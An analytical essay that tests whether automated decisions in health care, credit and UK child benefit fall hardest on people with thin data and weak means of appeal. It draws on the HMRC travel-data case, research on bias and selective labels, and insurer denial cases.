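# Automated decisions where data are thinnest and oversight is weakest: health care, credit and public benefits

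## The claim and how it can be tested

Hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use software to make, or help staff make, decisions such as which patient needs a scan, who may borrow and whose benefit should stop. Critics claim that these organisations use it first, and with the fewest limits, on the people they know least about and who are least able to object.

In May 2025 a mother living in Belfast flew to Italy for a short holiday and came home through Dublin. No one routinely checks passports at the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the British government's travel records showed her leaving but not returning. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays child benefit, stopped her payments and sent her a 12-page form to prove she still lived in the UK, according to The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport*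 (2025).

One family's trouble does not make a pattern, and the claim bundles together four statements, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Thin data: organisations hold less information, or worse information, about these people than about others.
- Early deployment: automated systems reach them sooner, or in greater number, than they reach better-off people.
- High autonomy: the systems they meet act with less human judgement in between.
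- Weak contestability: they find it harder to notice an error, to challenge it and to get it put right.

All four statements are comparisons, so each needs a second group. For example, a welfare office must have automated earlier or more fully than a bank or a well-funded hospital. A case fits the claim fully only if all four statements hold for the same system. Otherwise, combining evidence from different fields could suggest a pattern that no real system shows. Evidence of thin data tends to come from medical models, which usually advise a doctor, while evidence of high autonomy tends to come from benefit offices, where the fault often lies in a rule that somebody wrote.

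Even the Belfast case only partly fits the claim. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, 6.9 million families receive child benefit. Well-off parents can claim it, though high earners pay back some or all of it, so the scheme is weak evidence that automation reaches the poor first.

### Three kinds of thin data

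Thin data means too little information, or information too poor, to judge a person well. Sometimes the data include too few similar people. A statistical model predicts from patterns in past examples, its training data, and tends to predict badly for people whom those examples barely include. *Building a Healthier Future*, a 2025 white paper from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, gives an imagined case. Developers train a heart-risk model on people who wear fitness trackers, most of them younger, richer and more active than average. A clinic for uninsured patients then uses the model on older people with low incomes, and it misses many who are at risk.

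The data shortage is real. By the NAACP's figures, darker skin tones make up less than 15% of the training data in dermatology but about 40% of the US population. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes clinical datasets that come disproportionately from a few countries and from high-income hospitals. Part of the cause is poor record-keeping. *Voice EHR*, a 2025 paper on collecting health data through audio, notes that electronic records in rural areas and poorer countries are often missing or wrong, which skews the systems developers build from them.

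A lender can have a model built on millions of people much like the applicant and still know almost nothing about her. Her credit record may have too few accounts, or too short a history, to support a reliable score, which lenders call a thin file. A young adult who has never borrowed has a thin file, and a recent immigrant whose years of repayments abroad do not show up often has one too. Adding more borrowers to the training data would help neither of them. A blank record tends to count against a loan applicant, but in medicine it can make a sick person look healthy. The NAACP describes an algorithm that uses hospital visits as the sign of need, so patients who cannot afford to go are rated low risk.

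The Belfast mother was flagged because a rule relied on incomplete records. HMRC's scheme used data matching, in which an organisation compares two sets of records by rule and treats a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. In the pilot, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared a list of claimants with airline passenger information and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Airlines collect that information before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one. The pilot also left out ferries and trains, so a parent who flew to France and took the ferry home would have looked like an emigrant.

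The HMRC system used no training data. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident log, classes the affair as an "AI Incident", but the auditors describe a fixed comparison. Many benefit systems likewise apply rules that people wrote, with nothing learned from examples. This affects how they can be tested. Evaluators can measure a trained model's errors group by group, and its developers can retrain it. With a fixed rule, evaluators need to find out what the people who wrote it assumed about missing entries, because the rule can be right about everyone whose records are complete and wrong about nearly everyone else.

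In *Automating Inequality* (2018; introduction reprinted in the Milwaukee Independent), however, the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that marginalised groups face more data collection than others, at benefit offices, in heavily policed neighbourhoods and at borders. One of her cases is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect in the county around Pittsburgh. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *how algorithms worsen inequality*, she objects that the tool uses data only on families who have used public services, so harm to middle-class children does not appear in it. The tool's data are therefore thin on well-off families.

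The two views are partly compatible, since a benefit office may hold ten years of a mother's transactions but lack the one entry that would clear her. But if "thin" covers any record with a fault in it, every system would pass this part of the test. A case should count only where someone can identify the gap and show that it is wider for the people affected than for others.

### Who decides, and what counts as an error

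A decision-support system advises a person who makes the decision. The Allegheny tool is an example, since it gives hotline staff a risk score and they choose whether to open an investigation. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, a report to the UN General Assembly, describes an Australian system in which jobseekers had to report their activities on a digital dashboard, and a missed obligation could suspend their payments with no human decision maker involved.

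These labels apply to decisions more than to products. The NAACP imagines an AI coordinator for a patient with diabetes that would act autonomously when it changed the meal plan and provide decision support when it alerted the clinician to review the treatment. HMRC's scheme was also mixed, because the authority suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and staff weighed the evidence afterwards.

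An override is a staff member's power to replace the system's output in a given case. The NAACP warns that medical staff without proper training may defer to a prediction even when the error is evident. If nobody uses the override, the system is autonomous in practice. Staff also sometimes work around a system instead of deferring to it. Alston reports that caseworkers in Ontario resorted to subterfuge to get fair treatment for claimants out of new benefits software.

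Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Eubanks found how difficult this can be in practice. In October 2015, days after she had changed jobs and health insurers, four men beat up her partner, and the insurer refused claims of more than $62,000 for his surgery. The company blamed a missing date in a database. She suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged them, but she never found out, and no law required anyone to tell her. She had flexible hours and knew about such systems, and her employer's personnel department got the cover restored within days, but correcting the remaining bills still took a year. Hers was a professional, middle-class household, so the episode is some evidence that automated suspicion does not fall only on the poor, and that the poor have fewer means to fight it.

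A system can wrongly flag a person, which is a false positive, or wrongly miss one, which is a false negative. The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted* reports that HMRC's scheme flagged 826 families in Northern Ireland in its first full rollout. At least 742 of them, about 90%, proved eligible and were therefore false positives. Another 81 were not eligible, and three enquiries were still open.

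The share of flags that are wrong is different from the share of eligible families who are flagged. The earlier UK-wide pilot used a random sample of 200,000 claimants and led to 3,656 enquiries, of which HMRC judged 61% to concern ineligible people. The other 39%, about 1,400 families, were wrongly flagged, but they made up less than 1% of the eligible families in the sample. Nobody counted false negatives. For example, the pilot would have missed a claimant who had emigrated by ferry.

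### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precursor of the claim is the inverse care law, which Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, proposed in the *Lancet* in 1971. He wrote that the supply of good medical care "tends to vary inversely with the need", and held that the law operates more completely where medicine is more exposed to market forces (Warren 2018, *Julian Tudor Hart*, obituary in the *BMJ*).

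Applied to automation, the law suggests that the neediest will get automated tools last if those tools are good care. The NAACP fears this, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) raises the possibility that sophisticated tools will be concentrated in wealthy institutions that have the money and expertise to run them. The law suggests that the poor will get automation first only if it is a cheap substitute for good care. Quite possibly both happen, with rich hospitals getting tools that assist specialists and poor clinics getting tools that stand in for specialists they lack. Testing this conjecture would require figures on adoption.

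Eubanks brought the idea to welfare. Michigan Radio (2014) reported on an early version, her article "Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities". The article grew out of a conversation in 2000 with a young mother on welfare, who told her that a caseworker routinely looked through the purchases on her benefits card, and that people like Eubanks would be next. Eubanks's book argues more generally that governments test their most sweeping tools in what she calls "low rights environments", where few people expect accountability, and later extend them to everyone. She spent three years on the book and conducted 105 interviews, focusing on three systems: automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, a housing register for homeless people in Los Angeles, and the Allegheny tool. Because all three serve poor people, her material is strong on how such systems affect the people subject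 to them, but weaker on whether better-off people later met the same tools.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote that because welfare recipients are poor and powerless, governments impose conditions and intrusions on them that no one would accept in a pilot among better-off people. He could draw on about 60 submissions, from 22 governments and from campaigners, academics and others. But his claim is counterfactual, and testing it would take two similar schemes, one for welfare recipients and one for better-off people.

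### The case for automating where help is scarce

Alston himself thought that digital technology could do immense good for the less well-off, given deep changes in policy. Others go further and hold that scarcity is the best reason to automate. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, a 2026 review, argues that a diagnostic tool of modest accuracy may have substantial value where no specialist pathway exists, if it sorts patients safely and shortens the wait. On this view, evaluators should measure how many people a tool reaches as well as how often it is right, and compare it with the care those patients would otherwise get, which may be none.

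Some people who work in such places are hopeful too. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin asked 230 health workers who mainly serve uninsured patients to name the top benefit of AI, according to the NAACP. Of these, 39% named lighter administrative work, 24% better patient outcomes and 23% more accurate diagnosis. HMRC made a similar argument about benefits, reasoning that asking flagged families for proof was a smaller burden than making every claimant periodically reconfirm eligibility.

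None of this refutes the claim, but it limits what a case that meets all four conditions would prove. A tool in a clinic without a doctor could meet them all and still leave its patients better off. That argument depends heavily on the word "safely", though, and thin data are a reason to doubt that the tool is safe. Evidence is scarce on both sides. Tapera and Mgutshini (2026), in *Between the hype and harm*, looked for work on AI in health care and marginalised people in sub-Saharan Africa and ended up with 23 sources. Hopes of wider access and fears of deeper exclusion recurred in these sources, but only four were empirical studies.

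### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can explain why errors should grow as data shrink and what an organisation might gain by automating where few people complain, but it cannot show that any organisation did so.

Accuracy tests that compare groups are the most direct evidence on thin data. Researchers run a model on people whose outcomes they already know and count its errors for each group. These tests don't show whether doctors follow the predictions or whether any clinic in a poor district uses the model. Surveys of deployment are needed to find out when and where models are adopted, but a respondent who reports using AI may mean anything from a trial on one ward to a system that automatically rejects applications. Unless the questions cover who makes the decision, a survey provides evidence about early deployment but little about autonomy.

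Controlled trials, which give a tool to some patients or clinics and not to others, come closest to settling whether it helps. The result holds for the place where the trial was run and the alternative the tool was compared with, so a tool that works better than having no doctor may still work worse than a doctor. A trial also provides little evidence about why the tool was introduced there.

Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and question the staff responsible, so they are often the only good source on how a payment came to be stopped. But because inquiries are held after something has gone wrong, they cannot show how often similar schemes run without problems.

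Records of appeals and complaints are the most relevant evidence on whether people can contest decisions, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a low count may mean that there were few errors or that few people were able to protest. HMRC told the auditors that complaints about its travel-data scheme had stayed low, but by The Detail's count the scheme had wrongly suspended payments to almost 14,000 families.

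## How scarce data raises errors and hides them

One reason to expect thin data to lead to worse decisions is that developers fit a model to keep its total error low, and a small group adds little to that total. For example, a model that makes errors on 5% of a majority of 900 people and 30% of a minority of 100 has an overall error rate of 7.5%. Adding more people from the minority to the data reduces only part of the error.

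### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error on a group into noise, bias and variance. To see the difference, suppose a hospital could build the same heart-risk model many times, each time from a fresh sample of patients.

Versions of a model trained on different samples would make different predictions, because each sample contains different people. The error that comes from these differences is called variance. If a sample includes only ten patients from some group, one unusual patient can shift the predictions for the whole group, but he would have little effect among a thousand.

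Averaging all the versions of the model removes their disagreement, but the average can still be wrong. Bias is the distance between that average and the best possible prediction from the recorded facts. It arises when the form of the model does not suit the group. A model that draws a straight line between age and risk may fit a majority whose risk rises steadily but misfit a group whose risk jumps at age 50. Even with data on more patients from that group, the model could still only draw a straight line.

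Even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong, and the remaining error is called noise. Two patients may have the same age, weight and blood pressure, but only one smokes. If the clinic doesn't record smoking, a model can't tell them apart, no matter how many patients the developers add to the training data.

For models that predict a quantity, the error on a group is noise plus bias plus variance, and the gap in error between two groups comes from their differences in each part. The formula for yes-or-no predictions needs extra weights, because random variation sometimes corrects a prediction that would otherwise be wrong. For both kinds of prediction, recruiting more people from the group reduces variance. Reducing noise requires recording more facts about each person, and reducing bias requires a different kind of model. More flexible models tend to have more variance, so reducing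 bias often requires more people too.

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows how quickly variance falls in a simple case where two groups' outcomes differ only by a constant. Data from both groups help to estimate what they share, but only a group's own members help to estimate its constant. With n members in the training data, the group's error is the noise multiplied by 1 + 1/n, plus a small term for the shared part. The 1/n term adds 10% to the unavoidable error with ten members, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. In this case, having a decent number of members matters more for a group than making up a large share of the dataset.

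When Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five real datasets, the part of a group's error that depends on its own sample size, n, always fell much more slowly than 1/n. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, it fell for patients aged 55 and over roughly as n to the power of −0.2. At that rate, halving it takes 32 times as many patients from the group, compared with twice as many at a rate of 1/n. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact figures, since quite different curves fitted the same data. They also found that giving each minority member extra weight during training helped when a group was very small, but less than starting with a better mix of people.

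Chen and colleagues tested their split by training a model on US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negatives by 40%, but they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about four percentage points. The gap was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of men. They suggest that the recorded facts may explain men's pay better than women's in those jobs, which would make the gap a problem of noise.

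They also proved that when noise differs between two groups, no model can make equal errors on both unless it gets more information or predicts less well than the best available model. Thin credit files create this problem.

A small group does not always get worse predictions, however. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, although White patients made up 71%.

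### People unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the people a model learned from and the people an organisation uses it on. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, where they trained a skin-lesion model on photographs from several sources and varied how many came from each. The model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source when it had trained on none from that source.

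Alloula and colleagues also found that leaving some groups out of a model's additional training data made no difference to how well it worked for them. They kept the total number of images constant and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether its additional training used only their images or none of them. Groups that were rare in the original training data often gained nothing from extra images, and neither did some groups for whom the model had started out worst, so the usual explanations failed to predict who would benefit.

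Their own explanation concerns how the model represents images internally, as long lists of numbers. What the model learns from one group carries over to another if the two groups' images produce similar lists, but the model needs examples of both if the lists differ sharply. Their proof covers a simplified case in which developers retrain only the model's last layer, and their experiments cover four datasets. Still, the idea is useful because a developer can measure how much the groups' lists differ before paying to collect more data.

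### Outcomes that nobody records

Sometimes people are in the data but their outcomes are missing. A judge who keeps a defendant in custody never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, an example that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from earlier work on selective labels. Labels are selective when outcomes are known only for people who were treated, released, given a loan or investigated, so errors about everyone else go unseen.

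Developers of medical models often fill in missing test results by labeling untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) showed that this gives more false labels to whichever group doctors test less. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick patients in one group and 40 in the other. The records will show the disease in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second. A model trained on them will learn that the second group is healthier, although the disease is equally common in both.

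Leaving the untested patients out does not solve the problem either. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) further trained three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained the models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

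Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Schubert and colleagues then applied them to 42,671 patients whom doctors had not tested, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. For these patients the models scored between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from chance. They tended to rate patients who went on to have an event as safer than those who did not.

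The researchers attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, so a patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model will learn that association even though it does not hold among untested patients. Consistent with this, a model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored only 0.31 on untested patients, while models trained on types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71.

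The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of missed disease, so the size of the drop is uncertain. These limitations do not easily explain a score below 0.5, however. Untested patients also outnumbered catheterised patients by about 20 to one, so training data can be scarce for most of a hospital's patients.

### Underrepresentation by itself

These mechanisms usually occur together, which makes it hard to know how much harm comes from a group's absence alone. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, separated them by deliberately altering training data. They made eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group across seven public datasets. In one set of experiments they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they kept everyone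 but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They did not change the test data.

Their main measure was the gap between the groups in the share of actual positive cases a model identifies. The table shows that gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| What the model predicts, and for whom | Training data intact | Group removed entirely | 20% of its positive labels flipped | All its positive labels flipped |
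|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, unmarried and married | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, African-American and white defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low violent crime, communities grouped by ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, other ethnicities and white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under and older people | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
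| Disease on a chest X-ray, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumour, very dark and lighter skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, and significantly narrowed it in one. The skin result is the most surprising, given the shortage of images of darker skin that the NAACP describes in dermatology data. Removing every image of very dark skin widened the gap from 9 points to 11, a change that could be due to chance. False labels did more damage than missing data. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels to negative, an error like the one under-testing creates in medical records, significantly widened the gap in four comparisons.

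The harm from false labels depended on proxies, which are recorded facts that reveal a person's group even when the group is left out. Ceccon and colleagues measured the proxies' strength by training a second model to guess the group from the other facts. Its guesses were almost perfect in four comparisons, with an AUC above 0.9, and those four had the widest gaps once all the labels were false. The guesses were weakest for reoffending and employment, where even the worst labels made no significant difference. Without proxies, a model cannot easily learn to treat the group differently.

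In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out altogether gave a smaller gap than including it. The researchers conclude that hastily adding disadvantaged people to a dataset can do more harm than good. In most of the six, however, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

Some features of the experiments also made their main result more likely. The models did not receive the person's group as an input, so there was little specific to the group for them to learn. The skin model in the study by Alloula and colleagues shows that missing images can matter when they look different from the rest. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups to test models, where such data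 are hardest to replace.

### Why the error stays hidden

Testing a model on a small group needs more people than most small groups can supply. Take a screening tool whose sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is 90% in one group and 80% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (the test's power), while accepting a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist. The usual formula for two equal groups then gives the number of sick people needed in each:

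(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by luck, and the last is the difference. Only sick people count, because healthy people provide no information about sensitivity, so the number of people to screen is the number of cases divided by the prevalence, as set out in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review of methods for testing diagnostic tools. If 1% of people have the disease, finding 196 cases means screening 19,600 people in each group.

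A clinic that screens 2,000 people a year, all from the disadvantaged group, would need almost ten years to gather its half of the evidence. In a typical year it would see 20 cases. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss two of them and a tool with 80% would miss four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over those years, the worse tool would miss about 20 more patients than the better one.

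If the clinic accepted the 90% sensitivity found in a large trial elsewhere, it would need only about 86 cases of its own, but collecting them would still take more than four years. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, would require about 680 cases per group, or 34 years of screening. Common conditions are far easier to study. At 20% prevalence, the original comparison needs fewer than 1,000 people per group.

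A clinic that follows up only the patients its screening tool flags never finds out which of the others were ill, so it can't detect the missed cases however many people it screens. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats measuring disparity only among accepted applicants as the naive approach. The alternative is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model, but that model can learn only from accepted applicants.

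Reliable testing gets harder as groups get more specific. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), an analysis of clinical AI, 75% of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable test. The share fell to 31% for groups defined by two characteristics and zero for groups defined by three.

Some groups are so small that no result could convincingly show unfair treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a system that refuses half of all applicants. In a group of ten, at least nine would have to be refused to provide statistical evidence of unfair treatment, because eight or more refusals would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time. If the system refuses 80% of all applicants, even ten refusals out of ten would not be enough, since that would happen by chance about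 one time in nine. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about rare combinations of characteristics.

An audit that checks a model's errors group by group can find no gap between groups for several reasons. There may be no gap, the auditors may have looked in the wrong place, or a group may have been too small for the gap to show. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the audit's output looks the same in each case. They built artificial patient data with known flaws and ran an audit on it. One step, meant to identify the cause of a gap, was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they ran it on the wrong columns of data, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no warning. Artificial data can't show how often such silent failures happen in hospitals.

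Audit results also depend on the method. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), which audits models using the split between bias and variance, the existing tool SliceLine found no effect in any of 24 conditions at its default setting. False labels are even harder to catch. If the same under-testing affects both the training and test data, a model that repeats the error will score well on both.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

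Even if developers can neither fix nor measure the error, an organisation can have the software refer uncertain cases to staff instead of deciding them. Researchers call this abstention or deferral. Most methods start from the probability a model assigns to its answer. A prediction that a loan applicant has a 50% chance of repaying is as uncertain as possible, and a prediction of 99% is nearly certain. The organisation picks the cut-offs, and might send every applicant between 32% and 68% to a loan officer.

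Widespread deferral would work against the claimed pattern, because people with thin data would meet less automation than everyone else. They might not be better off, however. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined deferral under British law, with case studies on consumer credit and the risk of reoffending. They object that uncertain predictions fall disproportionately on under-represented groups. Two applicants with similar finances could therefore face different procedures. One would get a quick, consistent answer, while the other would wait longer for a decision that depends on which officer handles the file. They argue that this could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, unless the lender can show that the rule is a proportionate way of reducing errors.

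They prefer what they call selective friction, in which the officer always sees the prediction but gets a yellow warning flag when it is uncertain. Every applicant then goes through the same process, and the officer keeps whatever information the prediction contains. But the flag could also backfire. They worry most that when the model rates an applicant a good risk but is uncertain, the officer will refuse the applicant because of the flag or out of prejudice. Their argument is legal and they ran no experiment, so they leave open whether flags improve decisions.

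The distinction between noise and variance helps to show when a human reviewer could add something. If the model is unsure because the file is thin, an officer can reduce the noise by phoning the applicant and asking for new facts, such as rent receipts, but not by reading the same file. A clinic with no specialist may have nobody to defer to, so withholding a prediction could leave the patient with nothing.

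Deferral also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be wrong for the people deferral is meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues note that a model's probabilities can be accurate across a whole population but inaccurate within a group. The model would then send some members of that group to review unnecessarily and make confident mistakes about others. The ECG models show how this might happen. They had learned a relationship that was reversed among untested patients, and their training data could not have revealed the reversal.

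Adding a human reviewer to an automated decision can weaken the legal protection of the person it affects. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, someone subject to a significant, fully automated decision must be able to get information about it, ask for human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only where there is no "meaningful human involvement", and the limits of that phrase remain unsettled. Sargeant and colleagues warn that an organisation could therefore avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who approves almost everything, even though its decisions would still be automatic in practice.

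## Why an organisation might automate first where people cannot object

Errors that nobody sees or disputes cost an organisation very little, so it may have a financial reason to automate decisions about the people for whom its software is least accurate.

### A model of what errors cost

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An organisation automates a group's cases if the saving per case exceeds the expected cost of errors, which is:

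error rate × chance that the person notices and contests the error × cost of a successful challenge

The cost of a challenge includes staff time, back payments, compensation and legal fees. For simplicity, every challenge to a real error succeeds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 10% |
| Share of errors people contest | 50% | 5% |
| Cost of each successful challenge | $2,000 | $2,000 |
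| Expected cost to the organisation, per case | $30 | $10 |
| Harm to the people affected, per case, at $1,000 an error | $30 | $100 |

If the software saves $20 a case, the organisation will automate only group B, even though errors are more than three times as common there. It would gain $10 a case on group B and lose $10 a case on group A.

The manager who decides this does not have to wish group B harm, or even know its error rate. For every 1,000 cases in each group, she would see 15 successful challenges from group A and five from group B, and might honestly conclude that the software works better for B. She would also have little reason to improve it, because cutting B's error rate from 10% to 3% would save the people affected $70 a case but the organisation only $7.

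This reasoning is familiar from the economics of law. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that courts should generally add punitive damages for deterrence only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula divides the harm by the chance of punishment to set the penalty. In group A, $1,000 divided by 50% is $2,000. A challenge already costs the organisation that much, so it bears the full harm of its errors. In group B, the penalty would have to be $20,000.

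*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) formalises a similar choice. In its model, an organisation gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever is cheaper after including the risks of unreliability, legal breaches and lost reputation. Those risks are weighted by the organisation's own exposure, so its calculation leaves out harm that has no consequences for it. The model also offers a more innocent reason to automate welfare early. Development costs are spread over all of a system's uses, so an agency with millions of similar cases may automate before a small lender does, whoever its clients are.

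Customers can also punish errors by leaving, which the simple model doesn't include, but benefit claimants rarely can. Michigan Radio observed in its report on Eubanks that agreeing to be monitored is hardly a choice if food benefits depend on it.

But more complaints do not always produce better decisions. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed that officials whose superiors watch for complaints may give in to unjustified demands to avoid a complaint. Group A's 50% would then measure its members' power to obtain what they want as well as their power to correct mistakes. An agency can respond to this problem by ignoring complaints, including legitimate ones, or by delaying its decisions.

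### Do organisations count on silence?

The closest real case is Cigna, a private American health insurer. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for minor tests than to question them, because a manual refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It then introduced software that checks the test on a claim against a list of diagnoses that justify it. ProPublica reported, citing former employees and internal documents, that company doctors signed off the resulting refusals in batches without opening patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

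In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. Its staff had estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal, while creating "a negative customer experience". The company expected 5% of people to appeal, and a reporter on the investigation told PBS that this assumption was part of the cost-benefit analysis. If all 890 of those appeals had succeeded and each had cost $300 to handle, the handling costs and lost savings would have come to about $390,000, a sixth of the expected saving.

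Cigna (2023) replied that the software is not AI, that it checks claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim. Cigna also said that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. If so, many patients may not have appealed because they had lost nothing. The documents are good evidence that an insurer estimated the number of appeals before it automated a decision, but poor evidence that it sought out powerless people, since it was choosing among medical tests and its customers had private insurance. The data were not thin either, because the patient files existed and nobody opened them.

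In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, the families of two deceased patients allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut short older patients' care after hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, they say that the company relied on the tool because very few patients appeal, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections. UnitedHealth denies this and says that medical directors make every coverage decision. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, as reported in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents may show whether anyone at the company counted on few patients appealing.

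The defence illustrates how law can reduce a company's liability for errors. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), a court filing, the defendants maintain that federal Medicare law overrides the families' claims and that the families did not first complete the mandatory appeal process. If courts accept the second argument, a patient who finds the appeal too hard to complete also loses the chance to sue. But a company's defence in court is weak evidence of what its managers feared when they bought the software, and direct evidence that fear of liability influences deployment is hard to find.

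There is better evidence that poorer people contest decisions less often. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, patients with household incomes below $50,000 and their doctors challenge refused insurance claims less often than better-off patients do, and win less often. Expectations are part of the reason. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, a study of insurance refusals, patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to file one. An organisation can therefore affect the share of errors people contest through the wording of its letters and the length of its forms. Programmes aimed at poor people have tended to impose heavier paperwork, but *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) found that over 30 years the burden had fallen on average in most such American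 programmes.

Labour law is a useful comparison because researchers have counted the workers who stay silent. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed American retail and food workers and found that 38% had experienced breaches of labour law. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to managers, and 1.4% went to a government agency. Complaints to the government were eight times as common where workers had a union. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that employers' compliance explained only a small part of complaint activity. An agency that relies on complaints to find errors could therefore easily look in the wrong place.

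Even successful challenges may not change a system. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) discusses an Australian case in which some people had their debts overturned while the agency kept sending debt notices to others, many of whom never objected. In the model, the agency accepts the loss from each successful challenge and keeps using the system.

Organisations often buy their software from vendors, which further separates the people who choose a system from the consequences of that choice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that automation moves human discretion to the people who design or buy the system. A buyer can choose a cheap system whose mistakes fall on others, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much better it could have been. They also expect buyers to spend most on preventing the errors that attract blame. Officials,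 for example, may worry more about releasing a defendant who then reoffends than about detaining one who would not have. Their argument is based on incentives, not on purchasing records.

### When the alternative is nothing

A planner who cared only about the people affected might also automate group B first. Suppose, as before, that a correct diagnosis is worth $500 to a patient and an error costs $1,000. Group A's doctors make errors in 1% of cases, so their diagnoses are worth $485 on average (99% of $500, minus 1% of $1,000). Diagnoses from software with a 3% error rate would be worth $455. Replacing the doctors would save $20 a case but cost patients $30, so the planner would keep them.

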